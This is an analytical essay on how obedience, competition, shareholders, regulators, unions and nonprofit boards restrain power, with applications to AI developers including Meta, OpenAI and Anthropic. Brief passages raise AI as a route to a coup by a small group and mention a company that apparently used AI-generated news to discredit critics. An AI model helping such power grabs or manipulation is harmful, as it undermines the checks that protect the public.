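The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 shows how much a ruler depends on obedience. The plotters included the Soviet vice-president, the prime minister, the ministers of defence and the interior, and the head of the KGB, the secret police. Together they formally commanded nearly every soldier and policeman in the country. They wanted to stop a treaty, due to be signed on 20 August, that would have transferred much of the central government's power to the Soviet republics. On 18 August, their representatives visited President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday villa in Crimea and asked him to declare a state of emergency or hand over his powers. He refused, and they kept him there with his telephone lines cut.

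The next morning the plotters announced that Gorbachev was ill and that the vice-president had taken over, and they sent tanks into Moscow. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, whom voters had elected president of the Russian republic two months earlier. Yeltsin reached the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank outside, called the takeover illegal and asked for a general strike. Tens of thousands of people came to protect the building, and a few tank crews joined him.

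The plotters prepared to storm the building early on 21 August, with a KGB special unit called Alpha in the lead. Alpha's officers saw that an assault would kill many people and refused to go in. They also had reason to doubt that their superiors would protect them. In January, Alpha had helped seize the television tower in Vilnius, Lithuania, where civilians died, and Gorbachev had denied ordering it. The heads of the air force and the paratroops also opposed an assault. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby, but no one stormed the building. Later that day the defence minister withdrew the troops, and the coup collapsed.

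Many of the officers told their stories afterwards, when it was safer to have been on Yeltsin's side, and accounts differ on whether anyone gave Alpha a final order to attack. The plotters may have lost their nerve before the soldiers could refuse. Either way, their need for obedience restrained them, because they could not be sure that anyone would follow their orders.

A soldier who refuses an order alone is likely to face a court martial, but he is fairly safe if everyone else refuses too, so each soldier tries to guess what the others will do. Yeltsin made this easier to guess when he stood on a tank and publicly defied the coup plotters. He had also won an election, so officers who disobeyed the plotters could tell themselves that they were obeying a lawful president.

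Refusal does not always come in time to prevent violence. When protests broke out in Romania in December 1989, the army at first used force against the crowds. Svolik describes how it refused to continue after protests spread across the country, and within three days Nicolae Ceauşescu, the dictator, was under arrest. In Beijing earlier that year, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators around Tiananmen Square. His refusal made little difference because the authorities replaced and imprisoned him, and other officers carried out the orders. Soldiers killed at least several hundred people.

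Civilians can refuse too. In 1972, Richard Nixon's White House gave the head of the tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters locked the list in a safe and did nothing, although tax officials had been keeping political files only a few years earlier. In Britain, millions of people didn't pay the poll tax, a flat-rate local charge that was extended to England in 1990, and the government announced its abolition the next year. A ruler who lives on oil revenue has less to fear from such a protest because he depends less on taxes.

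This restraint could weaken without any change to a constitution. Rose Hadshar, a researcher interviewed by 80,000 Hours, expects AI to let a small group carry out a coup without the many willing people a coup needs today.

### Lawful force and peaceful replacement

A company that wants to evict a tenant has to ask a court, and state officers carry out the eviction. Unions and charities have to call the police when someone breaks into their offices. Only a government may decide for itself when to use force, which allows it to break up a company, jail a corrupt union leader or close a fraudulent charity. A government's victims often have nobody more powerful to turn to.

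In return, the best governments let the people they rule replace those in charge without violence. Shareholders and union members can also replace their leaders, but a factory's neighbours usually have no vote in the company that runs it, whereas nearly every adult citizen of a democracy can vote. When a democracy's government changes, the army and the police obey the new one, as happened peacefully in Hungary in 2026. Only about a quarter of the world's people live in a democracy, though, so the case for letting a government control AI developers depends heavily on which government it is.

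## Corporations: competition, owners and the law

Unlike a government, which can make people pay taxes and obey its laws, a supermarket has to persuade them to come in. Customers and workers can leave a company that treats them badly, shareholders can vote out its directors, and courts and regulators can punish it for breaking the law. These restraints protect different people, and each depends on conditions that are often not met.

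If a company's paint peels, customers will go elsewhere, provided another company sells paint and they can tell which is better. If its managers are cruel, workers will quit, provided someone else is hiring. If its directors waste money, shareholders can replace them, provided they find out and have enough votes. But if its factory dumps solvent in a river, the people downstream who never bought its paint can't take their business elsewhere, and they have no vote in the company. Only the law protects them, and it works if a legislature has banned the dumping, someone discovers it, and the company can't talk the regulator into ignoring it.

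### Customers and workers with nowhere to go

A monopoly takes away customers' power to leave. For much of the twentieth century, most Americans who disliked their telephone company could not switch to another. Similarly, workers in a town with one large employer can change jobs only by moving to another town.

Switching suppliers can be expensive even where rivals exist. A business that has built its software around one AI developer's model may have to rewrite and retest that software before switching to another. Still, several developers sell capable models, so their customers have a real choice. The developers have less choice when they buy chips.

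Competition does little to protect people who are neither a company's customers nor its workers, and it can make things worse for them. A paint company that pays to dispose of its solvent has higher costs than one that dumps it in the river, so customers who want the cheapest paint will buy from the polluter. An AI developer that spends three months checking whether its model could help someone make a weapon may likewise lose business to a developer that doesn't. More competition can lower prices and improve service, but laws are still needed to prevent harm to outsiders.

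### Owners who cannot act together

Shareholders are supposed to control the directors. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that shareholders in large American corporations no longer did. Bratton (2020), in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited*, credits Means with the book's statistics, which showed that corporate wealth was becoming more concentrated and ownership increasingly separate from control. Dissent's *The Corporation in America* summarises the argument as saying that stockholders had become passive and that their only real power was to sell. Sales can worry managers by lowering the share price, but the buyers are just as powerless as the sellers were.

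When a company has many owners, each has too little at stake to pay for removing bad directors. Suppose 10,000 people own equal parts of a company whose directors waste $50 million a year, and removing the directors would cost $1 million in legal fees and letters to shareholders. The shareholders as a group would gain far more than they spent, but anyone who paid the full cost alone would get back only $5,000 a year.

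Share ownership is less scattered today, because investment funds hold shares on behalf of millions of savers. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the fund manager BlackRock has 7.2% of the ordinary shares in Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models. An investor of that size can organise opposition far more easily than someone with ten shares. But BlackRock has only 2.8% of the votes at Meta, because the founder's shares carry more votes each.

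Meta's Class A shares have one vote each, and its Class B shares have ten. On 1 April 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, chairman and chief executive, controlled 99.8% of the Class B shares, which gave him 60.8% of the votes with about 13.5% of all shares. Someone who holds all the Class B shares has a majority of the votes as long as those shares make up more than one-eleventh of the total, or about 9.1%. Zuckerberg could therefore sell nearly a third of his holding and still outvote all other shareholders combined, if the shares he sold became Class A shares.

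In May 2026, a pension fund's proposal to give every Meta share one vote lost by 3.65 billion votes to 1.31 billion, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Shareholders other than Zuckerberg had fewer than 1.8 billion votes at the meeting, so most of the votes against must have been his. The shareholder newsletter *Meta AGM Results* calculates that 85.2% of the other votes supported the proposal, assuming he voted all his shares against it.

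Meta's board replied that the arrangement lets managers focus on the long term and that independent directors oversee them. The first point has some merit, because a founder whom shareholders can't dismiss can hold back a dangerous product even if it costs them a year's profits, though he can also release one over their objections. The second point is weak, because Zuckerberg's votes can decide whether those directors keep their seats.

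Equal votes might not do much for anyone outside the company, though. At the same meeting, shareholders voted on whether Meta should report on tying executives' pay to child safety. Shareholders other than Zuckerberg wanted more power for themselves, but by the newsletter's calculation, only 11.1% of their votes supported this proposal.

Not every AI company answers mainly to shareholders. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and a trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors.

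### How much fraud goes unnoticed

Shareholders, courts and regulators can act only on what they know. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much securities fraud, which roughly means misleading investors about something important, goes undiscovered.

These economists used the 2001 collapse of the energy company Enron as a natural experiment. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also audited about a fifth of large American listed companies, all of which fell under suspicion and had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reason to examine the old accounts closely. Journalists also examined them, as did investors who bet on falling share prices. The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the new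 scrutiny could expose it but could not have deterred it.

Suppose investigators find fraud at 6% of the former Andersen clients and at 2% of the other companies. If both groups were equally dishonest, and investigators found every fraud at the Andersen clients, then ordinary scrutiny catches only a third of fraud. In general:

share of fraud caught = rate found at other companies / rate found at former Andersen clients

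The economists applied this to four measures of misconduct:

| Measure | Companies caught, average year | Estimated share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | about 1% | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 13.5% | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in investors' lawsuits | 3.4% | 47% |
| Enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 2.6% | 52% |

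Dyck and colleagues trust the first two measures most, because new auditors were well placed to find that kind of misconduct. Combining them gives a best estimate that 33% of fraud is exposed, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. Since lawsuits exposed securities fraud at 3.4% of large companies in an average year, the true rate would be 3.4% / 0.33, or about 10%, with an interval from 7% to 14%.

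The two assumptions are reasonable but not certain. Before Enron's collapse, investigators had found no more fraud at Andersen's clients than at other companies, and after 2003 the difference between the two groups largely disappeared. If investigators missed some fraud at the Andersen clients, the true rate is higher than 10%. But nervous new auditors may have been quicker to label doubtful accounting as misconduct, which would make the estimate too high.

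The 10% figure also applies a catch rate for accounting misconduct to a broader class of fraud. Using the 47% catch rate from the lawsuits themselves would lower it to about 7%. The alleged frauds ended in settlements, so no court established that anyone meant to deceive, and the data cover 1998 to 2005, which includes a stock market bubble. It seems that around one large company in ten was misleading its investors in a typical year of that period, and that most of them avoided detection for some time.

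*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), an earlier paper by the same economists, examined frauds reported at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that detection depended on employees, journalists and industry regulators, rather than mainly on the investors, auditors and SEC officials who might be expected to catch fraud. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or stood to earn a reward. A company's secrets are therefore safest when few employees know them, and AI developers have good commercial reasons to keep that number small.

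### Regulators who serve the industry

Even a well-informed regulator may side with the companies it regulates. The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now call this regulatory capture, though Stigler never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

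Stigler thought of regulation as something industries buy from politicians, who need votes and money. A rule that keeps new airlines out of the market might be worth millions to each existing airline and cost each passenger a few dollars. The airlines will hire lobbyists, while most passengers will never hear of the rule. Members of the public, like shareholders, each have too little at stake to keep watch.

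Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks competed with them, especially over short distances. Farmers who owned trucks wanted high limits. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers had more of them and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, and so faced less competition from trucks. That fits his theory, but farmers are not much like a cartel. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as a legislature that cared only about the roads would do.

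Stigler's "as a rule" claims too much, as an essay in ProMarket argued on the article's fiftieth anniversary. Factories did not ask for most of the laws against pollution. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version that the economist Sam Peltzman defends. Even rules that do some good can protect large companies from small ones. American drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and a big company can afford the trials more easily than a small one. The banking rules that Congress passed in 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of business.

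The same could happen with AI. The largest developers could easily afford a rule that every powerful model must pass tests costing $20 million, but it might put a small one out of business. It could still be a good rule. But when a leading developer asks for regulation, legislators should find out how much it would cost that developer's rivals.

### What AI companies spend on politics

American law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Meta's total covers all its lobbying, including on privacy and children's safety, so the amount spent on AI lobbying is unknown.

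The campaign money is larger. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes many state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen sits on Meta's board. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger rules for AI.

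How much such donations influence policy is hard to tell. Donors prefer candidates who already agree with them and look likely to win, so a favorable vote after a donation is little evidence that the donation caused it. In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Several large technology companies favored the ban, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry part of what it wanted. He may well have done so without any donations, since he had opposed strict regulation of AI for some time.

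In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects AI companies to resist any government attempt to restrain AI development. He argues that people who rise to the top of these companies tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from it. Their lobbying may therefore be sincere, which would make it more persuasive. Barnett also worries that companies could use their own AI systems to sway public opinion, and mentions one that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, and this part of his argument is a forecast. He still considers the companies' influence reversible, unlike the public release of a dangerous model.

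Political spending on both sides is healthier than spending on only one. But both of these groups get large sums from people who build or invest in AI, and most people who will have to live with AI have no comparable fund.

### A company with an army

The East India Company shows what a corporation can do when it also has the powers of a government. The English crown chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. The Company kept soldiers to guard its trading posts. In 1757 they defeated the ruler of Bengal, and in 1764 they beat an alliance that included the Mughal emperor. The next year, the emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa.

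Tens of millions of people now paid taxes to a firm in London whose shareholders expected dividends. They could not easily leave, and they had no vote in the Company or in Parliament. The rains failed in 1769, and famine followed in 1770. A common estimate is that ten million people died, about a third of the population, though nobody counted the dead and some historians think the number was much lower. Drought started the famine, but the Company kept demanding its revenue. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, reported that the Company collected more in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine.

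The shareholders didn't stop this, because the revenue was theirs. Many members of Parliament owned shares in the Company, and men who had made fortunes in its service bought their way into the House of Commons. Parliament finally acted when the Company ran short of cash and asked for a loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 put a governor-general and a council in charge of Bengal, provided for a royal court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their letters about revenue and war. The India Act of 1784 created a board that included ministers and could overrule the directors on anything except trade and appointments. In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown.

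By then the Company had ruled parts of India for most of a century. The British state restrained it and eventually took away all its power, but then ruled India itself until 1947. Millions died in the famine of 1876–1878, and up to three million died in the Bengal famine of 1943. Parliament had protected Britain's finances and reputation from the Company, but it had left Indians under another ruler they could not remove.

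*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, compares the power of today's technology giants with the Company's, but concedes that they may lack its economic and military strength. This weakens the comparison considerably, since no AI company collects taxes or commands an army. The Company's history is more useful as a warning about state takeover. If a state takes over a company that has become too powerful, people are safer only if they have some control over the state.

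### What companies cannot do

Most companies are much less dangerous than the East India Company or a bad government, because they can't tax, conscript or imprison anyone. Most have rivals, and most want money, which they usually have to earn by selling people something. John Maynard Keynes, the British economist, thought it better for people to pursue wealth than power over their fellow citizens.

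Misconduct can also put a company out of business. Enron went bankrupt within weeks of admitting that the SEC was looking into its affairs. Arthur Andersen lost its clients and stopped auditing after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction unanimously, but too late to save the firm, so this restraint can be unjust as well as severe. By contrast, governments that have done far more harm than Enron have lasted for decades.

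Bankruptcy is less of a threat to a company that the state cannot do without. Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773 instead of letting it collapse, and the American government rescued its largest banks in 2008. An AI company whose systems ran hospitals, tax offices and parts of the army could expect similar help. To keep bankruptcy a real threat, a government would have to make sure, before the company got into trouble, that it could switch to another supplier.

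## Unions: members' votes and the power to stop work

A union's power comes from its members' ability to stop work together. A company can usually replace one worker who quits over low pay, but it can't easily replace 10,000 who walk out on the same morning. Strikes take organisation, because each striker loses wages, while everyone gets the raise whether they joined in or not. So members elect officers to collect dues, save for strikes and bargain with the employer, which gives the officers power over the members.

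Members can vote bad officers out or leave the union, but leaving only partly frees them from it. An American union that has won a majority in a workplace bargains for everybody there, so a worker who resigns still works under its contract. In about half the states, a private employer's contract can require him to keep paying for the bargaining. Employers can also restrain officers by refusing demands, waiting for the strike fund to run out or moving the work elsewhere. A 1959 law requires American unions to hold regular secret ballots and publish their accounts.

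### The iron law of oligarchy

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that votes do little to control the leaders of a large organisation. He studied mainly the German Social Democratic Party, to which he had belonged, and the unions allied with it. Socialists believed in equality more firmly than most people, so he thought that if a few leaders came to rule even socialist organisations, the same would happen anywhere.

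A union of 50,000 welders can't agree on a pay claim in a single meeting, as a union of 50 can, so it needs full-time officials. After a few years the officials know how to negotiate and how to read a company's accounts, skills that members don't learn as welders. The officials also edit the union newspaper, control the money and appoint the junior staff. A welder who wants to replace the president has to campaign after work, at his own expense, against someone whose name every member knows. Most members don't come to meetings. The president fights hard to stay because he would have to go back to welding if he lost.

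Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy, or rule by a few. His evidence came from a small number of European organisations, too few to establish a law, and he gave up on democracy and joined Mussolini's Fascist party in the 1920s. But each step of the mechanism is plausible, and it can work even when officials are honest.

Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an exception in *Union Democracy* (1956). The International Typographical Union, which represented American printers, had had two rival parties for decades. They ran candidates against each other, and members repeatedly voted presidents out. Lipset and his colleagues traced this to several conditions:

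- Strong local unions existed before the national one and kept much of their independence, so headquarters never controlled all the money and jobs.
- Printers often worked at night and spent their free time with other printers, in clubs and sports teams that the officers didn't run. They heard news there that the officers hadn't chosen, and some learned how to lead an organisation.
- Printers earned nearly as much as their officers, so a defeated president could go back to the print shop without losing much.
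- Members voted directly for the top officers, and no deep division of interests made either party afraid to let the other govern.

Most of these conditions counter a step in Michels's argument, since they spread skill and information among the members and make defeat bearable. But Lipset and his colleagues thought few other unions could meet them, and they were almost as pessimistic as Michels about the rest. A court can order a union to hold direct elections but can't make its members socialize after work. The printers' own union shrank as computers took over typesetting, and in 1987 it merged into a larger union.

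### The Teamsters and organised crime

The Teamsters, a union of truck drivers, warehouse workers and others, had much worse leaders than Michels described. Mobsters helped choose its officers and used one of its pension funds to finance casinos in Las Vegas. Three of the union's presidents from the 1950s to the 1980s went to prison. Members who objected risked a beating. They also couldn't vote for president, because convention delegates, many of them local officers, elected the president. The 1959 law was partly a response to corruption in this union, but the mob kept its influence for another thirty years.

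Federal prosecutors then sued, claiming that the mafia ran the union as a criminal enterprise. In 1989 the union settled by accepting a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement that brought in outside investigators and gave every member a vote for the top officers. Wiessner, a journalist who covered the case, reports that a review board permanently barred about 400 people from the union.

Letting members elect their leaders directly didn't guarantee honest elections. Ron Carey, a reformer, won the Teamsters' first direct election for president in 1991. After he won again in 1996, investigators found that his aides had diverted union money to his campaign. The court's officers overturned the result, barred him from the new election, and later expelled him from the union. A jury afterwards acquitted him of lying about the diversion. If members' votes had been the only check, he would probably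 have stayed in office.

A federal judge ended the oversight in September 2026. *After 37 years, federal oversight of Teamsters ends* (Gruenberg, 2026) reports that the oversight had cost members $4.5 million a year, or about $3.50 each, and had produced only three cases in the last two years, all minor. The union's own announcement, *U.S. District Court Grants End to 37-Year Federal Monitorship of Teamsters Union* (Deniz, 2026), quotes the outside reviewer as agreeing that the union can now detect and deal with major corruption itself. Direct elections remain, and experts told Law360 that these elections had been a key factor in keeping organised crime out (*Election Reforms Key As Teamsters Monitorship Winds Down*).

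But a candidate for president or secretary-treasurer needs at least 5% of the convention delegates' votes to get onto the members' ballot. In June 2026 only the two incumbents reached 5%, with 91.5% each, so they kept their jobs without a members' vote. Decker (2026), in *June 18, 2026*, mentions one potential challenger, who did not reach 5%. Outside oversight ended in the same year that members lost their say over the top two offices, at least until the next election. The threshold gave the delegates back much of the power that the decree had taken from them, although a low threshold is a reasonable way to keep out frivolous candidates.

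### The United Auto Workers and its monitor

An employer restrains union leaders only while it opposes them, and bribing them may cost less than giving the whole workforce a raise. Between 2009 and 2016, Fiat Chrysler executives made more than $3.5 million in illegal payments to officers of the United Auto Workers (UAW), some of whom were supposed to be bargaining against the company. Other officers spent members' dues on villas, golf and cigars. Two former UAW presidents went to prison.

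The United Auto Workers (UAW) settled with the Justice Department in 2020 and accepted a court-appointed monitor, the lawyer Neil Barofsky. In 2021 he ran a referendum on whether members should elect the top officers directly, and 89,615 of 140,586 voters, or 63.7%, said yes (UAW Monitor, *UAW International Officer Elections*). In the election that followed, Shawn Fain, a challenger, narrowly beat the sitting president, and workers rejected most incumbents (Michigan Public, 2023). In autumn 2023 Fain led strikes against all three big Detroit carmakers and won raises of 25% over the life of the contracts.

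Since then Barofsky has accused Fain himself of misusing power. In June 2025 he found that Fain had stripped the secretary-treasurer, Margaret Mock, of responsibilities because she refused to approve expenses (Banks, *UAW Prez Retaliated Against Union's Secretary, Monitor Says*, 2025). That November Barofsky credited the union with building the structures for an ethics programme but saw no path to lasting cultural reform (Lengel, *Monitor*, 2025). In April 2026 he concluded that Fain and his office had deliberately made false charges against Mock (Bloomberg Government, *UAW Head Falsely Accused Official of Wrongdoing, Filing Says*, 2026).

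The monitor's June 2026 report found that Fain had sought benefits for his fiancée and her sister, and had stripped a vice-president, Rich Boyer, of duties after Boyer resisted some of his actions (The Straits Times, *Federal monitor says UAW head Fain abused authority; Fain denies claims*). The union had already restored Boyer's duties after an earlier report, so the monitor had some effect. Fain denies the accusations and says Barofsky, the monitor, holds a grudge over the union's call for a ceasefire in Gaza and released the report just before an election to hurt him.

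Members re-elected Fain in October 2026. With eight of nine regions counted, he had more than two-thirds of the vote against five opponents, and Boyer had 14%, according to Truthout's *Shawn Fain's Victory in United Auto Workers Elections Keeps Union on New Course*. But only a little over 10% of the million or so active members and retirees returned a ballot, so about 7% of those eligible voted for him. Most of the members Truthout interviewed cared about their contracts, not quarrels at headquarters. Such voters can remove a president who bargains badly, but they are unlikely to protect an official who refuses to approve the president's expenses. Mock and Boyer both lost their posts, and Fain's allies looked set to hold every seat but one on the executive board, so the auto workers, unlike the printers, may have no strong opposition left at the top.

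The monitor also polices the elections. In September he ordered a regional director, Dave Green, to stop pressuring staff who supported an opponent. Voters could not easily have stopped him themselves, since most would never have known about the threats.

However, nobody elected Barofsky, and the union pays for his work. His oversight is due to end in early 2027, but Eckert, in *Le président du syndicat United Auto Workers a été réélu*, reports that he could extend it if he finds the reforms insufficient. That gives him an interest in finding problems, though it doesn't make his findings false. The Justice Department is also investigating Fain, but it supported ending oversight of the Teamsters. A veteran Teamster told Gruenberg that this happened now because the union's president is close to Donald Trump. The Teamsters had other grounds for release, including a 2015 plan to wind the oversight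 down. Still, a union leader who has to fear the government or hopes for its favours is less free to oppose it.

### Ten million members against a state

A large enough union can restrain a government, as Solidarity did in Poland. In August 1980, managers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk dismissed Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator and activist, months before she was due to retire. Her colleagues occupied the yard, and strikers from hundreds of other workplaces joined them in a single committee so that the government couldn't settle with one factory at a time. The state owned nearly all of these workplaces, so the workers were striking against the government. On 31 August the government agreed to allow independent unions and the right to strike. About ten million of Poland's 36 million people joined Solidarity.

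The government took most of this back in December 1981. General Wojciech Jaruzelski declared martial law and interned thousands of activists, and police shot and killed nine miners at the Wujek colliery. Solidarity's power to stop production didn't protect its leaders while soldiers and police obeyed orders.

Solidarity survived underground, and after new strikes in 1988 the government agreed to partly free elections. In June 1989, its candidates won all the lower-house seats open to them and 99 of the 100 Senate seats, and one of its advisers then became prime minister. The failing economy and Mikhail Gorbachev's unwillingness to send Soviet troops also contributed, but without millions of organised workers, the government would have had much less reason to negotiate.

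### When both sides are strong

In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that power often creates its own opposition, because buyers have a reason to organise when sellers are strong, as do workers when employers are strong. American unions were strongest in industries such as steel and cars, where a few large companies did the hiring. Big retail chains similarly forced big manufacturers to lower their prices. Galbraith called this countervailing power, and he wanted governments to help weaker groups build it, since they often couldn't do so alone.

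George Stigler, who later proposed the theory of regulatory capture, objected in 1954 that Galbraith had not shown why two powerful sides would serve the public instead of dividing the gains between them. A simple example shows the problem. Suppose a company without rivals makes a product for $20 and can sell 100 units minus one for every dollar of its price. It earns most by charging $60, which sells 40 units for a profit of $1,600. If a union then wins raises that add $20 to the cost of each unit, the best price is $70:

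| | Before the raise | After the raise |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $60 | $70 |
| Units sold | 40 | 30 |
| Company's profit | $1,600 | $900 |
| Extra pay for workers | $0 | $600 |

The workers gain $600, but customers pay more and get less, and some workers may lose their jobs. If the union had taken a share of the profit instead, the price could have stayed at $60, but it wouldn't have fallen. Galbraith conceded that when demand is strong, employers can grant raises and pass the cost on to customers. Countervailing power protects the people who have organised, and everyone else needs competition or the law to protect them.

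### Bargaining over AI

Some 11,500 film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under their contract with the studios, AI cannot count as a writer, so a studio can't use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay. A studio can't make writers use AI, and must tell them if material it gives them came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

The contract binds only the studios, so it does not stop an AI developer from training a model on scripts. The writers got only a clause reserving their right to object to such training. The AI terms also do not require a studio to hire anyone. A separate clause that sets a minimum number of writers for many television series may protect more jobs than the AI terms do.

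The actors' union SAG-AFTRA later won rules on consent and pay for digital replicas of actors' voices and faces, after its own 2023 strike. Its strike against video game companies, which began in July 2024 and lasted nearly a year, won performers the right to suspend their consent during a strike. Without that right, a company could have kept making new dialogue with the voices of striking performers. More broadly, strikes lose their force if AI can do the strikers' work, and this right addresses one case of that problem.

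Most people who build AI have no union. In July 2026, staff at AI companies expressed a collective view on the pace of development in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A letter can work when the signers are hard to replace. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the Pentagon contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. But no contract with the staff protected the promise, and Google dropped it in 2025.

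A union could have asked for a binding agreement, but American law requires employers to bargain only over pay, hours and working conditions, which would probably not include when to release a model. Many AI employees also own shares in their companies, so slowing down could cost them a lot of money. Their strongest form of leverage for now is probably the threat to resign, which OpenAI's staff used successfully in November 2023.

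No one has seriously proposed that a union hold advanced AI itself. Money is one obstacle, since the UAW had about $825 million in its strike fund before the 2023 strikes, far less than a leading developer spends on computing in a year. A union's officers also answer only to its members, who are a small part of the public. And a union that owned an AI developer would no longer have a separate employer to bargain with.

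Israel's Histadrut, a federation of unions founded in 1920, owned factories, a construction company and a bank, and became the country's largest employer after the state. Workers in its factories therefore had to bargain with companies that their own union owned. The Histadrut also ran the largest health fund, which required its patients to belong to the federation. When a law separated the fund from the federation in 1995, more than half of the Histadrut's members left. A union that controlled advanced AI could keep its members in a similar way, by refusing access to anyone who resigned.

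## Nonprofits: a mission and no owners

Suppose a charity collects money in Ohio to buy grain for a famine in Sudan. The donors will never meet the people who eat the grain, and most could not find out whether it arrived. If the charity had shareholders, its managers could ship half the grain, pay out the rest of the money as dividends and send the donors the same photographs as if they had shipped all of it.

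The American law professor Henry Hansmann used this kind of problem to explain why nonprofits exist in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). A nonprofit can't pay its profits to the people who control it, a rule he called the non-distribution constraint. Managers who can't keep the money have less reason to cheat people who can't check what they are getting.

Like donors, some paying customers can't easily check what their money buys. A man who pays for his mother's nursing home may see it for only two hours a week, and if she has dementia, she can't tell him about the rest. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies. All the statistically significant differences favoured nonprofit homes in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in only three. Ownership isn't randomly assigned, so differences between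 the homes' patients may explain part of the gap, but Hansmann's theory predicts a gap in that direction.

Managers can still benefit themselves under the constraint by raising their own salaries, hiring relatives or working less hard. The constraint also keeps out investors. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so, as Hansmann pointed out, it has to grow on gifts, loans and past surpluses. Those sources can support a soup kitchen, but not a nonprofit that needs billions of dollars for computers.

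### Who watches the board

When a nonprofit's directors choose their own successors, no shareholders or members can vote them out. Donors can stop giving, but they usually can't sue over money they have already given. Suing is mainly the job of the state attorney general, who in most states is an elected official with many other duties. The American states have more than a million charities, and *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) counted about 355 full-time staff overseeing them. Almost a third of the oversight offices had less than one full-time person for the work.

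New York's case against the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, shows what an attorney general can do when she does act. Wayne LaPierre ran the NRA for more than thirty years. Letitia James, the attorney general, sued in 2020. The evidence at trial included private flights for LaPierre's family and holidays on a contractor's yacht. In February 2024 a jury found that he had cost the NRA $5.4 million and told him to repay about $4.4 million beyond what he had already returned. It also held a former finance chief liable for $2 million, and found that the NRA had failed to protect whistleblowers and filed false reports with the state. The judge later barred LaPierre from paid work at the NRA for ten years.

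Long-standing members elect the NRA's 76 directors, so the problem was not a lack of voters. The directors kept LaPierre on, while Oliver North, the NRA's president, left in 2019 after pressing for a review of its legal bills. Michels had described a similar pattern in unions.

James was not an ideal guardian either. She had called the NRA a terrorist organisation while running for office, and she asked the court to dissolve it, which the judge refused to do. The jury's verdict makes it hard to dismiss the findings as political. Still, an attorney general who can investigate only a few charities can choose to pursue her political opponents. The case also took three and a half years to reach a verdict.

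The jury had a question it could answer, since most people can tell that a family holiday is not a charitable purpose. OpenAI's board was supposed to judge whether releasing a powerful AI model benefits humanity, which is much harder.

### Why OpenAI started as a charity

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. They wanted to develop AI for everyone's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and worried about what would happen if a single company, such as Google, developed it first. The backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI received about $130 million.

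By 2019 OpenAI needed far more than that for computing. It set up a subsidiary that could take money from investors but limited what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2023.

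The cap offered less protection than it appears to, because an investor who can multiply her money by 100 wants growth nearly as much as one with no limit. The real protection came from the nonprofit's board, which controlled the subsidiary and on which investors had no votes.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman, who lost his seat and resigned from the company the same day.

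The four directors were within their rights to dismiss Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that they had no legal duty to increase profits for shareholders. Microsoft had no seat or vote on the board and got only a few minutes' warning. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's next board concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, although it did not think Altman's conduct had required them to dismiss him.

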